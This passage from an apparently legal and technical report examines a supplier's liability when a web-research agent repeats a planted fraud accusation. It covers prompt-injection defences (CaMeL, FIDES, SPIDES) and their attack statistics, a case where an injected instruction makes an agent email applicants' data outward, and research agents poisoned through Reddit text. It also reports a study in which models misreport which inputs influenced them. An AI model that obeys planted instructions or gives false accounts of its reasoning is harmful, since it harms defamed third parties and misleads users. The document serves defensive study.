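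For the Ostrey report, the program would search the web, fetch some pages, have the quarantined model summarise them and show the manager the result. It would contain no step that emails or pays anyone, and the newsletter could not add one. If the manager had asked the agent to pay the deposit, the program would contain a payment step. But the account number would come from a web page, so a sensible policy would make the interpreter stop and ask.

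CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent passes text to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) asked three agents, each running CaMeL, to send a colleague a summary of some job applicants. The researchers had planted an instruction in the applicant database. It had no effect on the agent that read the database or the one coordinating the work. But the coordinating agent put the summary into its message to the third agent, which treated the whole message as its user's instruction and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

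The researchers fixed this by sending untrusted text through a separate channel, with its labels attached. In a larger test with five models, planted instructions succeeded in 12.9 percent of runs without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent separately, and none with the separate channel. A supplier that uses one agent for research and another for email would need something similar.

Planning without seeing the screen is especially awkward for agents that operate a computer through it. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner prepare for possible pop-ups and errors, which took an average of 213 lines of code per task. Their agent kept at most 57 percent of the performance of the best unprotected agents. Attackers could not add steps to the plan, but they could influence which of its steps the agent took. For example, an advertisement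 disguised as a cookie notice could send the agent to the attacker's site, because the plan already included steps for handling cookie notices.

### Letting the planner see more

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planning model work one step at a time and see some results. The planner receives any data that would not make its context less trusted, and a variable name in place of the rest. If it needs a fact from a hidden text, it can query a quarantined model for an answer of a fixed type. For example, to decide whether to create a calendar entry, it may only need to know whether an email requests a meeting. A yes or no cannot contain an attacker's instruction, so a policy can allow actions that depend on it. The planner can also read a hidden text in full, but its context then becomes untrusted and the checks block many later actions.

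*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adapts this approach to agents that use a web browser. Browsers make labelling harder, because one page can mix the site owner's text with strangers' comments and the user's private details. Actions are harder to classify too, since a click might open a link or delete an account. SPIDES relies on site operators to label the parts of their pages, and on the user to list the sites whose operators they trust. It treats everything on other sites as untrusted. As in FIDES, the planner sees variable names in place of untrusted and private text until it chooses to reveal that text.

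SPIDES automatically allows a click or form submission on a trusted site, where the user may be logged in, only if nothing untrusted influenced it. For actions that only send data, it also allows requests that untrusted text may have influenced, if the receiving site is allowed to see the data. It asks the user to approve any action that breaks these rules.

An unknown newsletter would not be on the manager's list, so SPIDES would treat all of it as untrusted. If a respectable trade newspaper were on the list but had not labelled its readers' comments, an instruction planted in a comment would count as the newspaper's own text, because SPIDES treats unlabelled text on a trusted site as trustworthy. Until sites label their pages, the protection is weakest on the sites that users trust. Zverev and colleagues argue that labelling would not be a great burden, because many sites already provide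 similar information for accessibility.

An answer of a fixed type can also be false. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) describes a competing design for browser agents, in which the agent never sees the untrusted parts of a page and gets only restricted answers about them. In the SPIDES tests, this design stopped every planted instruction, but planted data still misled the agent in 43 to 63 percent of runs, depending on the model, though only six scenarios tested this. The design failed because it did not control what the agent did with the answers. SPIDES did control this, and it stopped the attacks in all six scenarios.

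### What the protection costs

Much of the testing used AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel, banking and workplace-chat tasks in which some of the data contains planted instructions. The CaMeL figures below come from other researchers' reruns. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran the banking tasks on two models, and *SecureClaw* (2026) reports running the whole benchmark. The FIDES figures are averages over AgentDojo's four sets of tasks, using GPT-4o. SPIDES ran on 28 mock websites with five recent models.

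| Design and tasks | Tasks completed without the checks | Tasks completed with them | Successful attacks with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, banking | 67% and 71% | 37.5% on both models | 0 of 588 |
| CaMeL, all of AgentDojo | Not reported | 30% | 0 of 629 |
| FIDES, all of AgentDojo | 84% | 50% | 0 |
| SPIDES, mock websites | 58–91% | 67–86% | 0 |

The second column describes CaMeL with its policies switched off, but for FIDES and SPIDES it describes an ordinary agent. In the FIDES test, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent. AgentDojo counted three successes against FIDES, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and concluded that they were not real violations.

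CaMeL completes fewer tasks for two reasons. First, its planner cannot see the data it is working with. Even with the policies switched off, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points on a different benchmark, although the drop was only 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Better models also help FIDES, which completed 61 percent of tasks with OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Second, the policies themselves block some tasks. They roughly halved the number of banking tasks completed in the reruns by Garby and colleagues, partly because some of those tasks require the agent to act on an untrusted file, which the policies are meant to prevent.

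SPIDES reduces task completion much less. Three of the five models completed 5 to 11 percentage points fewer tasks with it than without protection, while the two Claude Opus models did at least as well as before. The main model refused fewer tasks because SPIDES hid passwords and phishing messages from it. The attack test was also severe, because in 50 of the 56 scenarios, if planted text reached the planning model, the researchers replaced the model's next action with the attacker's choice. The attack results therefore depend little on the models' own resistance.

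But SPIDES needed 1.84 human approvals per completed task, and the test assumed an ideal user who could always tell a harmless request from a dangerous one, while real users are less reliable. SPIDES also roughly doubled the cost of running the models, to between $0.37 and $1.42 per task.

Legally, these designs bear on control over what the agent does, and so on whether the supplier took reasonable care in variants 5 and 6. Losing half of all tasks is a heavy burden, which a court might not expect every supplier to accept. But the manager wanted a report, and the agent could still have written it under a rule against emailing strangers or paying anyone after reading the web. A supplier that left out such a rule would be in much the same position as the tug owners without radios.

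The protection is weaker when the user tells the agent to obey a document. Garby and colleagues built an agent that resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Labels cannot separate a real bill from a false one in that situation, so they can only block both. If the manager had asked the agent to pay whatever Ostrey's invoice said, it would also be harder to argue that the payment was entirely the attacker's act.

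### A false claim in an honest summary

None of these designs stops variants 1 to 4. Costa and colleagues treat a reply to the user as inconsequential, so their policies do not check it, and SPIDES allows the quarantined model's text to go to the user. Even when every safeguard works as intended, the quarantined model can summarise the newsletter faithfully and pass the summary to the software that displays it, and the manager then reads that Ostrey is facing prosecution for fraud.

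One of the AgentDojo attacks tells the agent to say that the user should absolutely visit a certain place because it is gorgeous. FIDES does not try to prevent this, because the instruction changes only the text of the reply. Costa and colleagues point out that the text keeps its untrusted label, so the software could show the user that label or block the text. Blocking it would often make the agent much less useful. It would remove the entire Ostrey report, because all the sources are web pages.

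In *Attacks by Content*, Schlichtkrull (2025) tested 19 models, all from 2025 or earlier, on 60 fictional scenarios. In each, a search had returned a misleading document, and the model, acting as an agent, had to decide whether to include it in a summary for its user. When they had no other information, the models passed on between 62 and 98 percent of the documents.

Even a small amount of planted text can end up in an agent's output. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) describes an experiment with three systems that write long research reports. About 130 planted words at the end of a Reddit thread made up less than 4 percent of the text the systems retrieved. When a system retrieved the thread, the planted material appeared in 30 to 53 percent of its reports.

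### Quotations the model cannot alter

A supplier that wants to argue that an accusation is a third party's statement needs the words to be the third party's. A model that is only told to quote may not copy them exactly. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) reports that models often produce quotations that differ from the source by a few words. Even a one-word change can make an accusation more serious, for example if "investigated" becomes "charged".

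A safer method is quotation by reference. The model chooses a document and marks where the passage begins and ends, and ordinary software copies the passage into the report. *Explicit Evidence Grounding* uses a related method in which the model writes the quotation itself, but software limits it to words that match the source. Both methods guarantee that the quotation matches the source, provided the software rejects references to passages that don't exist.

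This gives variant 1 its best chance under the rules that depend on whose words they are. The supplier can argue that it only delivered the newsletter's sentence and that, under section 230, the attacker provided all of it. In Germany, a visible quotation from a named source makes readers less likely to take the accusation as the supplier's own. But none of this helps the supplier under the republication rule.

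CaMeL and FIDES would label the quarantined model's summary untrusted because the newsletter influenced it, but the model still chose the summary's wording. The supplier could not present the summary as a quotation from the newsletter just because both carried the same label.

Exact quotations can also mislead, as with the medical website's list of things not to do during a seizure. Software can reduce the risk by copying whole sentences and including the heading above them, but it cannot make the agent's own introduction fair. If the agent writes "Ostrey is a risky choice" and then quotes the newsletter, a reader may reasonably think the agent believes the accusation.

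### A second source for accusations

Quoting a claim doesn't establish that it is true, so a supplier needs another measure to check for truth. The agent's software could look for sentences that accuse a named person or company of a crime or other serious misconduct. Before including one in a report, it would search for an independent second source or an official record. If it found neither, it would leave the accusation out or present it as unconfirmed.

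Schlichtkrull proposes a similar process based on automated fact-checking. The agent chooses which claims are worth checking, looks for evidence, considers how reliable the source is, decides what to believe and explains its decision to the user. Choosing the claims first reduces the work, because most sentences in a report could do little damage even if wrong.

Information about the source seems to help more than contrary evidence. The models Schlichtkrull tested passed on 3 to 77 percent of the misleading documents when they had a fact-check of the claim, and 0 to 50 percent when they had a warning about the source instead. The warning worked better than the fact-check for every model. With both, 18 of the 19 models passed on 10 percent or less.

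This is encouraging for a company like Ostrey, because there may be no contrary evidence to find. People don't publish denials of accusations they haven't heard of. But the agent can notice that the newsletter has no named owner and search court records for the supposed prosecution.

The second source has to be independent, and a different web address does not prove that. An attacker can easily create two newsletters, and Germain's hot-dog claim gained apparent support from a BBC article that said it was untrue. The software therefore has to check whether one page relies on the other and what each page says about the claim. Even then, a page that gives no source is weak confirmation, so a court record is much better than a second article for confirming an alleged prosecution.

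The rule will sometimes keep the agent from asserting something true. If one good newspaper breaks a story about a real fraud, no other source may exist for days. In that case, the agent should still warn the manager, attributing the accusation to the newspaper and saying that it found no confirmation.

A corroboration rule mainly affects the question of care, and Ostrey's expert witness would look for this kind of precaution. If the agent presents an uncorroborated accusation as a rumour, it also has a better claim to the protection for private warnings in § 602 of the Restatement. The supplier should be stricter about its agent's public posts.

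### Approval before anything goes out

A supplier can also hold outgoing emails and posts until the user approves them. Users who are asked too often may approve without reading, so the software should ask only about messages that could do serious harm, such as an accusation addressed to people the user never mentioned.

The request also has to include enough information for the manager to decide. The manager would learn very little from "Send 50 emails?" A useful request would include the accusation, its source, the list of recipients and a note that the manager never asked for these messages. Most people would then refuse, and variant 5 would end without harm to Ostrey.

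If the manager approves the emails anyway, the comparison with a hacked account no longer works, because the manager has read the accusation and chosen to send it. Legally, the manager is now a republisher, though one who may not know the accusation is false. The supplier can argue that a person made the decision, but that argument would be weak if the approval screen had left out the source or most of the recipients.

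### Does checking make the supplier more liable?

A cautious lawyer might object that a supplier will expose itself to more claims by checking more, as Prodigy did by screening its users' messages.

The objection is mostly wrong about labels. A label of "untrusted" shows that a text came from outside, which is true of every web page the agent reads, and reveals nothing about Ostrey. Quoting by reference does not tell the supplier anything new either.

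The objection is stronger for corroboration. Suppose the software searches for a second source, finds none, and the report still states the accusation as fact. Ostrey could then argue that the supplier had reason to doubt the accusation, and the supplier would probably look worse than if the software had never searched. To prevent this, the software itself should remove the accusation or add the qualification when the search fails, rather than leaving that to the model.

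Where section 230 applies, the supplier should not lose its immunity over a correct note that an accusation is unconfirmed, because the note does not contribute to what makes the accusation unlawful.

Never checking might help the agent's supplier against a claim by a public figure, but the supplier doesn't choose whom its users ask about. An agent that researches suppliers will mostly write about ordinary companies like Ostrey, and a deliberate decision not to check would be hard to defend if one of them sued for negligence.

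## What would a log need to show?

Ostrey Castings may sue many months after the purchasing manager read the report. By then the attacker may have deleted the newsletter page, the supplier may have replaced its model, and nobody will remember what an approval screen looked like. A court would have to rely on whatever the supplier recorded at the time. The court would want to know six things, and an ordinary chat transcript covers only some of them.

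| Fact | Why it matters | Is it in a chat transcript? |
|---|---|---|
| What the source said | It shows whether the attacker supplied the accusation | No, or only as a link |
| What the agent said | These are the words Ostrey complains of | Yes for the report, often not for emails or posts |
| What changed between them | Turning "investigated" into "charged" can cost the supplier a privilege or immunity | No |
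| What the user asked | Asking for every accusation differs from asking for a short report | Yes |
| Who approved the output | A manager who approved an email chose to send it | Rarely |
| Who had been warned | It bears on knowledge and on reasonable care | No |

A log should include a copy of the page the agent received, because the page at a link can change. Germain edited his hot-dog article after AI systems had begun to repeat it, and an attacker can also change a page after an agent reads it. Some sites show agents a different page from the one people see, so a screenshot from the manager's browser would not prove what the agent read.

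### Recording the agent's steps

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, gives the fullest account of what to record. It uses "execution provenance" to mean a structured record of an agent's run, including how the parts relate to each other. Evidence tracing is a narrower view of that record, covering only which material supports, contradicts or feeds into each claim.

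For each search, the software would record the query, the pages returned and the passages that entered the model's context. For each tool call, it would record the tool, the inputs the model supplied, the permissions and the result. It would link each claim in the output to the passages it came from, and record the source of anything the agent saves to memory. If the agent saves "Ostrey faces prosecution" in its notes without a source, next month's report could repeat the accusation and nobody could trace it to the newsletter.

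A chronological list of events doesn't show how they are connected. It might show that the agent fetched a web page and later sent an email, but not whether the email's recipient or text came from the page, the user or the model. The survey therefore defines nine relations between the parts of a run, four of which matter most here.

| Relation | What it means | How anyone can establish it |
|---|---|---|
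| Use | The software supplied this text to this step | The software records it directly |
| Derive | This text is a copy, summary or other reworking of that one | Someone compares the two texts, or the agent reports it |
| Support | That text gives good reason to believe this claim | A person or a model judges the two texts, or the agent asserts it |
| Depend on | The step would have gone differently without that text | Someone reruns the step without it, or tracks the flow of information |

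In variant 4, the agent writes that Ostrey's finance director left because of the prosecution. The agent used every page it fetched, and its sentence draws partly on the newsletter and partly on the trade news, but neither page supports the claim that the prosecution was the reason for the departure.

More detailed logging cannot establish dependence, because dependence concerns what would have happened in a run that never took place. The survey recommends logging each step rather than each word, and spending the money saved on the ability to rerun the agent.

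Wang and colleagues also report that few current systems combine detailed records with several uses, such as checking claims, enforcing safety rules and auditing. None of the 25 entries in the survey's benchmark catalogue tests the whole chain from source to action. The descriptions of the systems do not mention any protection against someone editing the log afterwards.

That last gap would matter most in court, because the supplier keeps the log and is also the defendant. The supplier could deposit a digital fingerprint of each day's log with an outsider, which would make later deletions or changes detectable without revealing the contents. This would prove only that nobody had altered the log afterwards. It would not expose an original error, such as the software wrongly recording that a page supported a claim.

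### Matching words and actual influence

A source can match a sentence without having influenced it, so shared wording, though the easiest link to look for, doesn't prove that the sentence came from that source. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the example of a model that could already produce an answer, then finds a document that agrees and cites it. The citation is correct, but the answer did not come from the document. Likewise, if a respectable site had repeated the newsletter's accusation, the agent might cite that site even though it included the accusation because of the newsletter.

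A source can also influence an output without matching its wording. In variant 5, the hidden instruction to warn other buyers may share no phrase with the emails it caused. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026), which traces poisoned passages, therefore reports both the stretch of text that best accounts for the answer's content and the smallest stretch whose removal disrupts the poisoned behaviour.

Shared wording helps to show who provided the information, which matters under section 230. Evidence of influence helps to show whose instruction the agent followed and whether the attacker's page led to the repetition for which Ostrey wants damages.

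The usual measure of influence is the change in the probability of an output when one source is removed from the context:

influence of *s* = log P(*Y* | *C*) − log P(*Y* | *C* without *s*)

Here *Y* is the output, *C* is everything in the model's context, and *s* is the source under test. *AttriBoT* (2024) calls this leave-one-out attribution. A score of zero means removing the source doesn't change the output's probability, and a positive score means the source made the output more likely. With natural logarithms, a score of about 2.3 means ten times more likely, and 6.9 means about a thousand times.

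Suppose an expert tests the sentence about the finance director. The probabilities below are illustrative. A real sentence would have a far lower probability because the model could word it in many ways, but only the ratios affect the score.

| Removed from the context | Probability of the sentence | Influence of what was removed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 | – |
| Newsletter | 0.0002 | 6.9 |
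| Trade news | 0.0004 | 6.2 |
| Ostrey's own website | 0.19 | 0.05 |

Influence scores are evidence about what caused the sentence, so they cannot replace a comparison of the texts. The supplier might argue that the newsletter's high score makes the attacker the author of the sentence, but the trade news scores almost as high, and nobody would call the trade paper the author. The sentence depended on both sources, and someone has to read them to see that neither gave a reason for the departure.

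The measure can also miss a cause. Suppose the attacker posts the accusation on two sites, and the agent reads both. Removing either page might lower the probability of a sentence only from 0.3 to 0.28, a score of 0.07, because the other still contains the accusation. Removing both might lower it to 0.0003, a score of 6.9. An expert should therefore remove similar pages together as well as one at a time. One of the measures in *ContextCite* (2024) removes several sources at once. A low score may also mean that the model had already learned the claim in training, which is unlikely for a new rumour about a small company but more likely for one that has been online for years. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) addresses this complication.

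The same formula works for actions. *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) applies it when an agent is about to take a consequential action, such as sending a message, and compares the influence of the user's request with that of each outside text. The request normally has the most influence, but when an injection succeeds, the request loses most of its influence and the planted text has the most. In variant 5, removing the newsletter might cut the probability of sending the emails from 0.5 to 0.0005, a score of 6.9, while removing the manager's request might cut it only to 0.4, a score of 0.2. Those figures, again illustrative, would be good evidence that the attacker, not the manager, directed the emails.

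These tests need one run of the model with everything in place and another for each source, so a report based on 40 pages needs 41 runs. Some companies' interfaces do not support the calculation. Kim and colleagues avoid both problems by running the calculation on a smaller model, citing evidence that influence scores are similar across models. This may be good enough for stopping attacks as they happen, but in court Ostrey's lawyer would object that the supplier had tested a different model from the one that wrote the report.

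An expert without access to probabilities could instead rerun the task many times with and without the newsletter and count how often the accusation appears. Either way, the log has to preserve the full context and the exact model version and settings, and the supplier has to keep that version available. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes aligning logs and replaying inputs as the main methods for an investigator who can examine only part of a system. It also lists, as a possible cause of an incident, a system that worked as designed and did harm without any attack. The invented explanation in variant 4 is close to that, since the attacker never asked for it.

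### Why not just ask the model?

Asking the agent which source it relied on would be much easier. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such answers are accurate in *Did the Model Use That?* They gave eleven leading models quiz questions along with a user's suggested answer, and told the models to end by naming any information they had relied on. A suggestion counted as influential if the model gave the suggested answer after seeing it, but gave that answer at most once in four attempts without seeing it.

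Nine of the eleven models credited influential suggestions in only 1 to 31 percent of cases. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.5 credited 71 and 55 percent of them, but also credited 65 and 23 percent of the suggestions that had made no difference. The suggestions came from users, not web pages, so the rates may differ for an agent. Still, a model's account of what influenced it would be poor evidence if the model usually omits the real influence, or names one whether or not it mattered.

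Reading the model's written reasoning is not a reliable alternative. Zhou and colleagues trained a model to acknowledge influence in its reasoning. It scored 0.74 there but 0.50 in its final answers, which is no better than guessing. Training the final statement directly worked better, raising the scores of four open models to between 0.85 and 0.90.

The survey ranks an agent's reports about itself as the weakest kind of provenance. The supplier should still log these reports, because they are part of what the agent told the manager, but should label them as the agent's own account. A court should give them little more weight than the chatbot's "admission" in *Starbuck*.

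### A log entry for variant 4

An entry for the sentence about the finance director could look like this. All the details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | "Write a short report on Ostrey Castings as a possible supplier" |
| Source A | newsletter.example/ostrey, captured 12 November 2026, 14:02:11 UTC |
| Source A, content hash | 9f2c…e71b, full copy stored |
| Source A, passage | "Ostrey Castings is facing prosecution for fraud" |
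| Source B | tradenews.example/people, captured 12 November 2026, 14:02:19 UTC |
| Source B, content hash | 41d8…07aa, full copy stored |
| Source B, passage | "Ostrey's finance director left in the spring" |
| Trust label | Untrusted (both sources) |
| Output | "Ostrey's finance director left because of the fraud prosecution" |
| Type of transformation | Synthesis; causal link found in neither source (judged by comparison software) |
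| Detector flags | Source A: hidden text telling AI agents to warn other buyers. Source B: none |
| Response to flag | Instruction not followed; page kept as a source |
| Second-source check | Not run |
| Earlier complaints about this claim | None |
| Approval | None; report delivered automatically at 14:03:05 UTC |
| Model and settings | Exact version and settings, with the full context stored for a rerun |

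The digital fingerprint mentioned above, called a content hash, is a short code that software calculates from a file. Changing even one character of the file produces a different code. If the attacker later rewrites the page, the hash can show that the supplier's stored copy matches what the agent captured. The hash would be of little use without that copy, because nobody can reconstruct a page from the hash.

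The trust label is the same for both sources, so it does not show which one was deceptive. The type of transformation is more useful, but it is a judgment rather than an observation. The entry therefore names the software that made that judgment, and an expert for either side can compare the passages and disagree with it.

This entry would help the supplier answer one accusation, because it proves that the claim about the prosecution came from the newsletter and that nobody had complained about it. It would hurt the supplier on another, because it also proves that the agent invented the reason for the director's departure and that the software had found hidden text on the page before the report went out.

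If somebody approved the output, the approval field needs more than their name. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough where people and AI systems work together, and proposes recording points of human oversight and who owned the final decision. For an email to the manager's contacts, the record of oversight should include what the approval screen displayed.

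### What the log costs

The agent in the example can read the manager's email, so a complete record of its context may contain private messages, passwords and confidential prices. It would also contain a false accusation against a named company and a damaging story about its former finance director. Anyone who stole the log would get all of this at once. The survey recommends collecting less, restricting access, encrypting records and deleting them on a schedule, but it also notes that whatever the supplier removes to protect privacy may be what somebody needs to check.

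Storage is a smaller problem for text. If each report draws on 30 pages of 100 kilobytes, the pages for a million reports would take up about 3 terabytes. The supplier could reduce this by storing identical pages once and referring to them by hash. Screenshots would need much more space, and keeping old models ready for reruns could cost more than storing the text or the screenshots.

Logs can also be used against the supplier in a lawsuit. In American litigation, each side can demand relevant records from the other, and a company that expects a lawsuit must stop deleting them. Ostrey's lawyers could search the supplier's logs for other reports that repeated the accusation, including some that Ostrey had never heard about. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, lets the European Commission's AI Office order companies it supervises to give access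 to their AI systems and to retain relevant data. The AI Office may use what it collects only for the purposes of the Act, so Ostrey could not simply ask it for the file.

Lawyers may worry most about the log entry that records the detector's flag. If the entry is time-stamped, it proves that the supplier's software raised the flag before the report went out. Whether an unread flag counts as knowledge is a separate legal question.

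A supplier is better protected by recording a sensible response beside each flag than by leaving the flag out of the log. If a copy of the page survives, an expert can run the detector on it again and show what it would have found. A supplier that recorded every harmless step but not its warnings would also have to explain that choice. A flag followed by "page excluded" or "accusation marked as unconfirmed" is evidence of care, whereas one followed by "page kept as a source" will be hard to defend however the supplier words it.

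### What the AI Act requires

The logging duty in the EU's AI Act covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. *Article 12*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help to identify risks and major changes to the system, and to monitor it in use. Article 12 sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. These records must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. Article 12 does not require other systems to keep source pages, hashes or detector flags.

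*Article 26*, on the European Commission's website, adds duties for deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use a system. In the Ostrey example, the manufacturer is the deployer and the supplier is the "provider". Deployers of high-risk systems must keep any automatic logs that they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk of the kind the Act defines, they must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend its use. A logged warning could therefore require a deployer to take these steps, whatever its value as evidence in a libel case.

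Neither article's duties apply yet. The July 2026 amendment postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems listed by field of use, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for those covered by EU product-safety law. The law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among these fields of use. Systems on the market before the relevant date will be covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

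An agent that researches suppliers of metal parts probably falls outside the Act's logging requirements. The same agent might be covered if an employer used it to assess job applicants, who could well include the finance director. Even then, the Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short. A claimant in England normally has a year to sue for libel, so a company that kept its logs for only six months could have deleted them before the claim arrived.

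## What marking should travel with relayed content?

The supplier's log stays with the supplier. The purchasing manager sees only the report, and a colleague who gets it by email may see only one sentence of it. For these readers to know where the accusation against Ostrey Castings came from, its source has to be attached to the accusation itself.

A mark on a sentence can show that a machine wrote it, that it came from a particular source, or that nobody has checked it. Each of these can be true without the others. If an agent copies a line from a court record, the line has a reliable source and no machine wrote it. The agent's explanation for the finance director's departure (variant 4) was written by a machine, appears in no source and went out unchecked.

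The label "AI-generated" conveys only that a machine produced the text. Even that is wrong for the exact quotation in variant 1, because the attacker wrote the sentence. Readers who distrust AI may attribute the accusation to a software error, when somebody wrote it to damage Ostrey. Others may believe it more readily than they would believe an anonymous newsletter, since software has no motive to harm the company. Neither group would learn from the label that the newsletter exists.

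### How content credentials work

Content credentials attach a signed history to a file. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, describes the method in its technical specification, *Content Credentials*.

Suppose the agent delivers the Ostrey report as a PDF. The supplier's software writes a list of statements about the file, called assertions, such as that an AI model generated the text at a certain time. One assertion contains a content hash of the report, which ties the list to that exact file. The software signs the list with a key that only the supplier holds. A reader's program can check the hash and the signature, so it will detect any later change to the report or to an assertion. A program that later edits the file can add its own signed list and keep the earlier one, so the file builds up a history of edits.

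The list can also name "ingredients", meaning other material that went into the file, including an AI model's input. The supplier could list the newsletter and the trade news, with a hash of each page. But a list for the whole report does not show which page each sentence came from, so the supplier would have to add that.

A valid signature proves who made the record and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the content is true. The attacker could sign the newsletter page too, which would give the false accusation valid credentials.

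Text loses its credentials easily. If the manager copies a sentence from the PDF into an email, the credentials stay in the PDF. The specification has three methods for attaching credentials to text, and a software library, *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, supports all three. Web pages can hold the credentials in their code, structured documents can hold them in a comment, and plain text, which has neither, can hold them in invisible characters.

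Credentials can be hidden in a sentence using Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number. Unicode includes 256 invisible "variation selectors", which normally choose between forms of the preceding character, such as the plain and colour versions of a symbol. A byte also has 256 possible values, so each byte of the credentials can become one selector. Credentials of 3,000 bytes would add 3,000 invisible characters to a sentence with perhaps fifty visible ones.

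These characters are meant to survive copying and pasting. According to the documentation of another library, *c2pa_unstructured_text*, the specification reserves this method for cases where nothing else is feasible. The same library can also strip the characters out. In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, a note for the committee that maintains Unicode, Constable and Hadley (2026) object that the method breaks Unicode's rules on variation selectors. They add that Unicode has already dropped several similar uses of invisible characters.

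Attackers can hide instructions to an agent in invisible characters, so a sensible supplier will strip those characters from incoming text, and with them any credentials they hold. Copying only part of a text also breaks the link between the text and its credentials, because the hash covers the whole text. C2PA allows credentials to be stored in an online repository when a format cannot hold them, but someone who reads a sentence pasted into an email has no way to find the right entry.

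### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, in this case the agent's supplier, to put a machine-readable mark on AI-generated text, images, audio and video and to offer a means of detecting it. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that reached the market on or after that date. Older systems had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover.

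Two European Commission documents explain how to comply. The *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the Commission's reading of the law, but that reading does not bind the courts. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted, contains detailed technical measures. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Commission accepts it as a way to demonstrate compliance and says about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July.

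Neither document requires an agent to show where relayed text came from. The guidelines expressly do not require "a full provenance chain", and the European Commission explains that the mark concerns how content was made, not who made it. The code encourages signatories to record the AI system's name, its provider and the time, but does not extend this to the pages the system read. During drafting, WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation, listed "provenance chain integrity" among the areas that needed strengthening. The final code still leaves this more detailed information optional.

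The closest thing to a duty about sources is that signatories must make their best efforts to keep recognisable metadata, such as content credentials, when their AI system transforms marked material. This could preserve a reputable publisher's credentials, but the attacker's newsletter might not have any.

The rules fit the Ostrey variants awkwardly. The European Commission exempts output that merely reproduces existing content from marking, but not summaries and paraphrases. A quotation alone would need no mark, but a report that mixes it with the agent's own sentences would, and the mark would cover the attacker's sentence too. AI translation counts as a minor change, so an agent could translate a foreign-language accusation against Ostrey without marking it. The emails in variant 5 need a mark if they are long enough, because people will read them, but the payment in variant 6 does not,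 because it is a browser action. Some internal business output is exempt, but only if it is strictly technical, which a report on a supplier's reputation hardly is.

The code requires both signed metadata and a watermark for files such as PDFs, but only a watermark for plain text. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, notes that only C2PA's technology currently meets the metadata criteria.

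A text watermark is usually a statistical pattern, made by nudging the model towards certain words and detected by counting how often they appear. Detection takes a fair amount of text, so the code exempts very short passages and requires a watermark above 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. The sentence accusing Ostrey is about ten words long. The model must also have some choice of words, and an exact quotation leaves none, so the attacker's sentence would not contribute to the pattern even in a watermarked report. The code allows signatories to show which parts of a text their AI changed but doesn't require it.

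Readers may not find the mark. The code requires providers to connect their detectors by 2 February 2027, but until they do, someone who receives an unfamiliar text may have to try one detector after another. Article 50 requires a visible disclosure when a deployer publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. The manager's private report falls outside that rule, and a disclosure would again show only that AI was involved.

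### How well citations work

Most AI products already mark sources in a simpler way, by linking to them. TBS Graduates' *'Nobody needs AI to search the internet,' German court rules*, an article on the Munich case, reports two findings that suggest these links work badly. Google's Gemini 3 reportedly provided "inaccurate source links 56% of the time", and a Pew survey reportedly found that most users do not click on source links. The article is less precise than the original reports, and it presents both findings as data cited in the case, although the Munich judgment cites no evidence of how people read overviews.

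The 56 percent comes from Oumi, an AI company that tested AI Overviews for the New York Times. Oumi searched Google for questions from SimpleQA, a collection of difficult factual questions with known answers (Webb, 2026, *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*). One AI model judged whether each overview answered the question correctly, and another compared every claim in the overview with the passages the overview linked to.

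| Result | Gemini 3, main test (1,609 questions) | Gemini 3, comparison (158 questions) | Gemini 2, same 158 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 9% | 6% | 11% |
| Correct answer, all claims supported | 39% | 38% | 52% |
| Correct answer, at least one claim unsupported | 52% | 56% | 37% |

In the smaller comparison, 56 percent of overviews gave the right answer but also contained something their linked passages did not support. The links themselves were not inaccurate. The Decoder described the figure as a share of correct answers, but that share would be about 60 percent in this comparison. The New York Times, in an extract in beSpacific's *How Accurate Are Google’s A.I. Overviews?*, more carefully said that more than half of the accurate responses linked to sites that did not completely support them.

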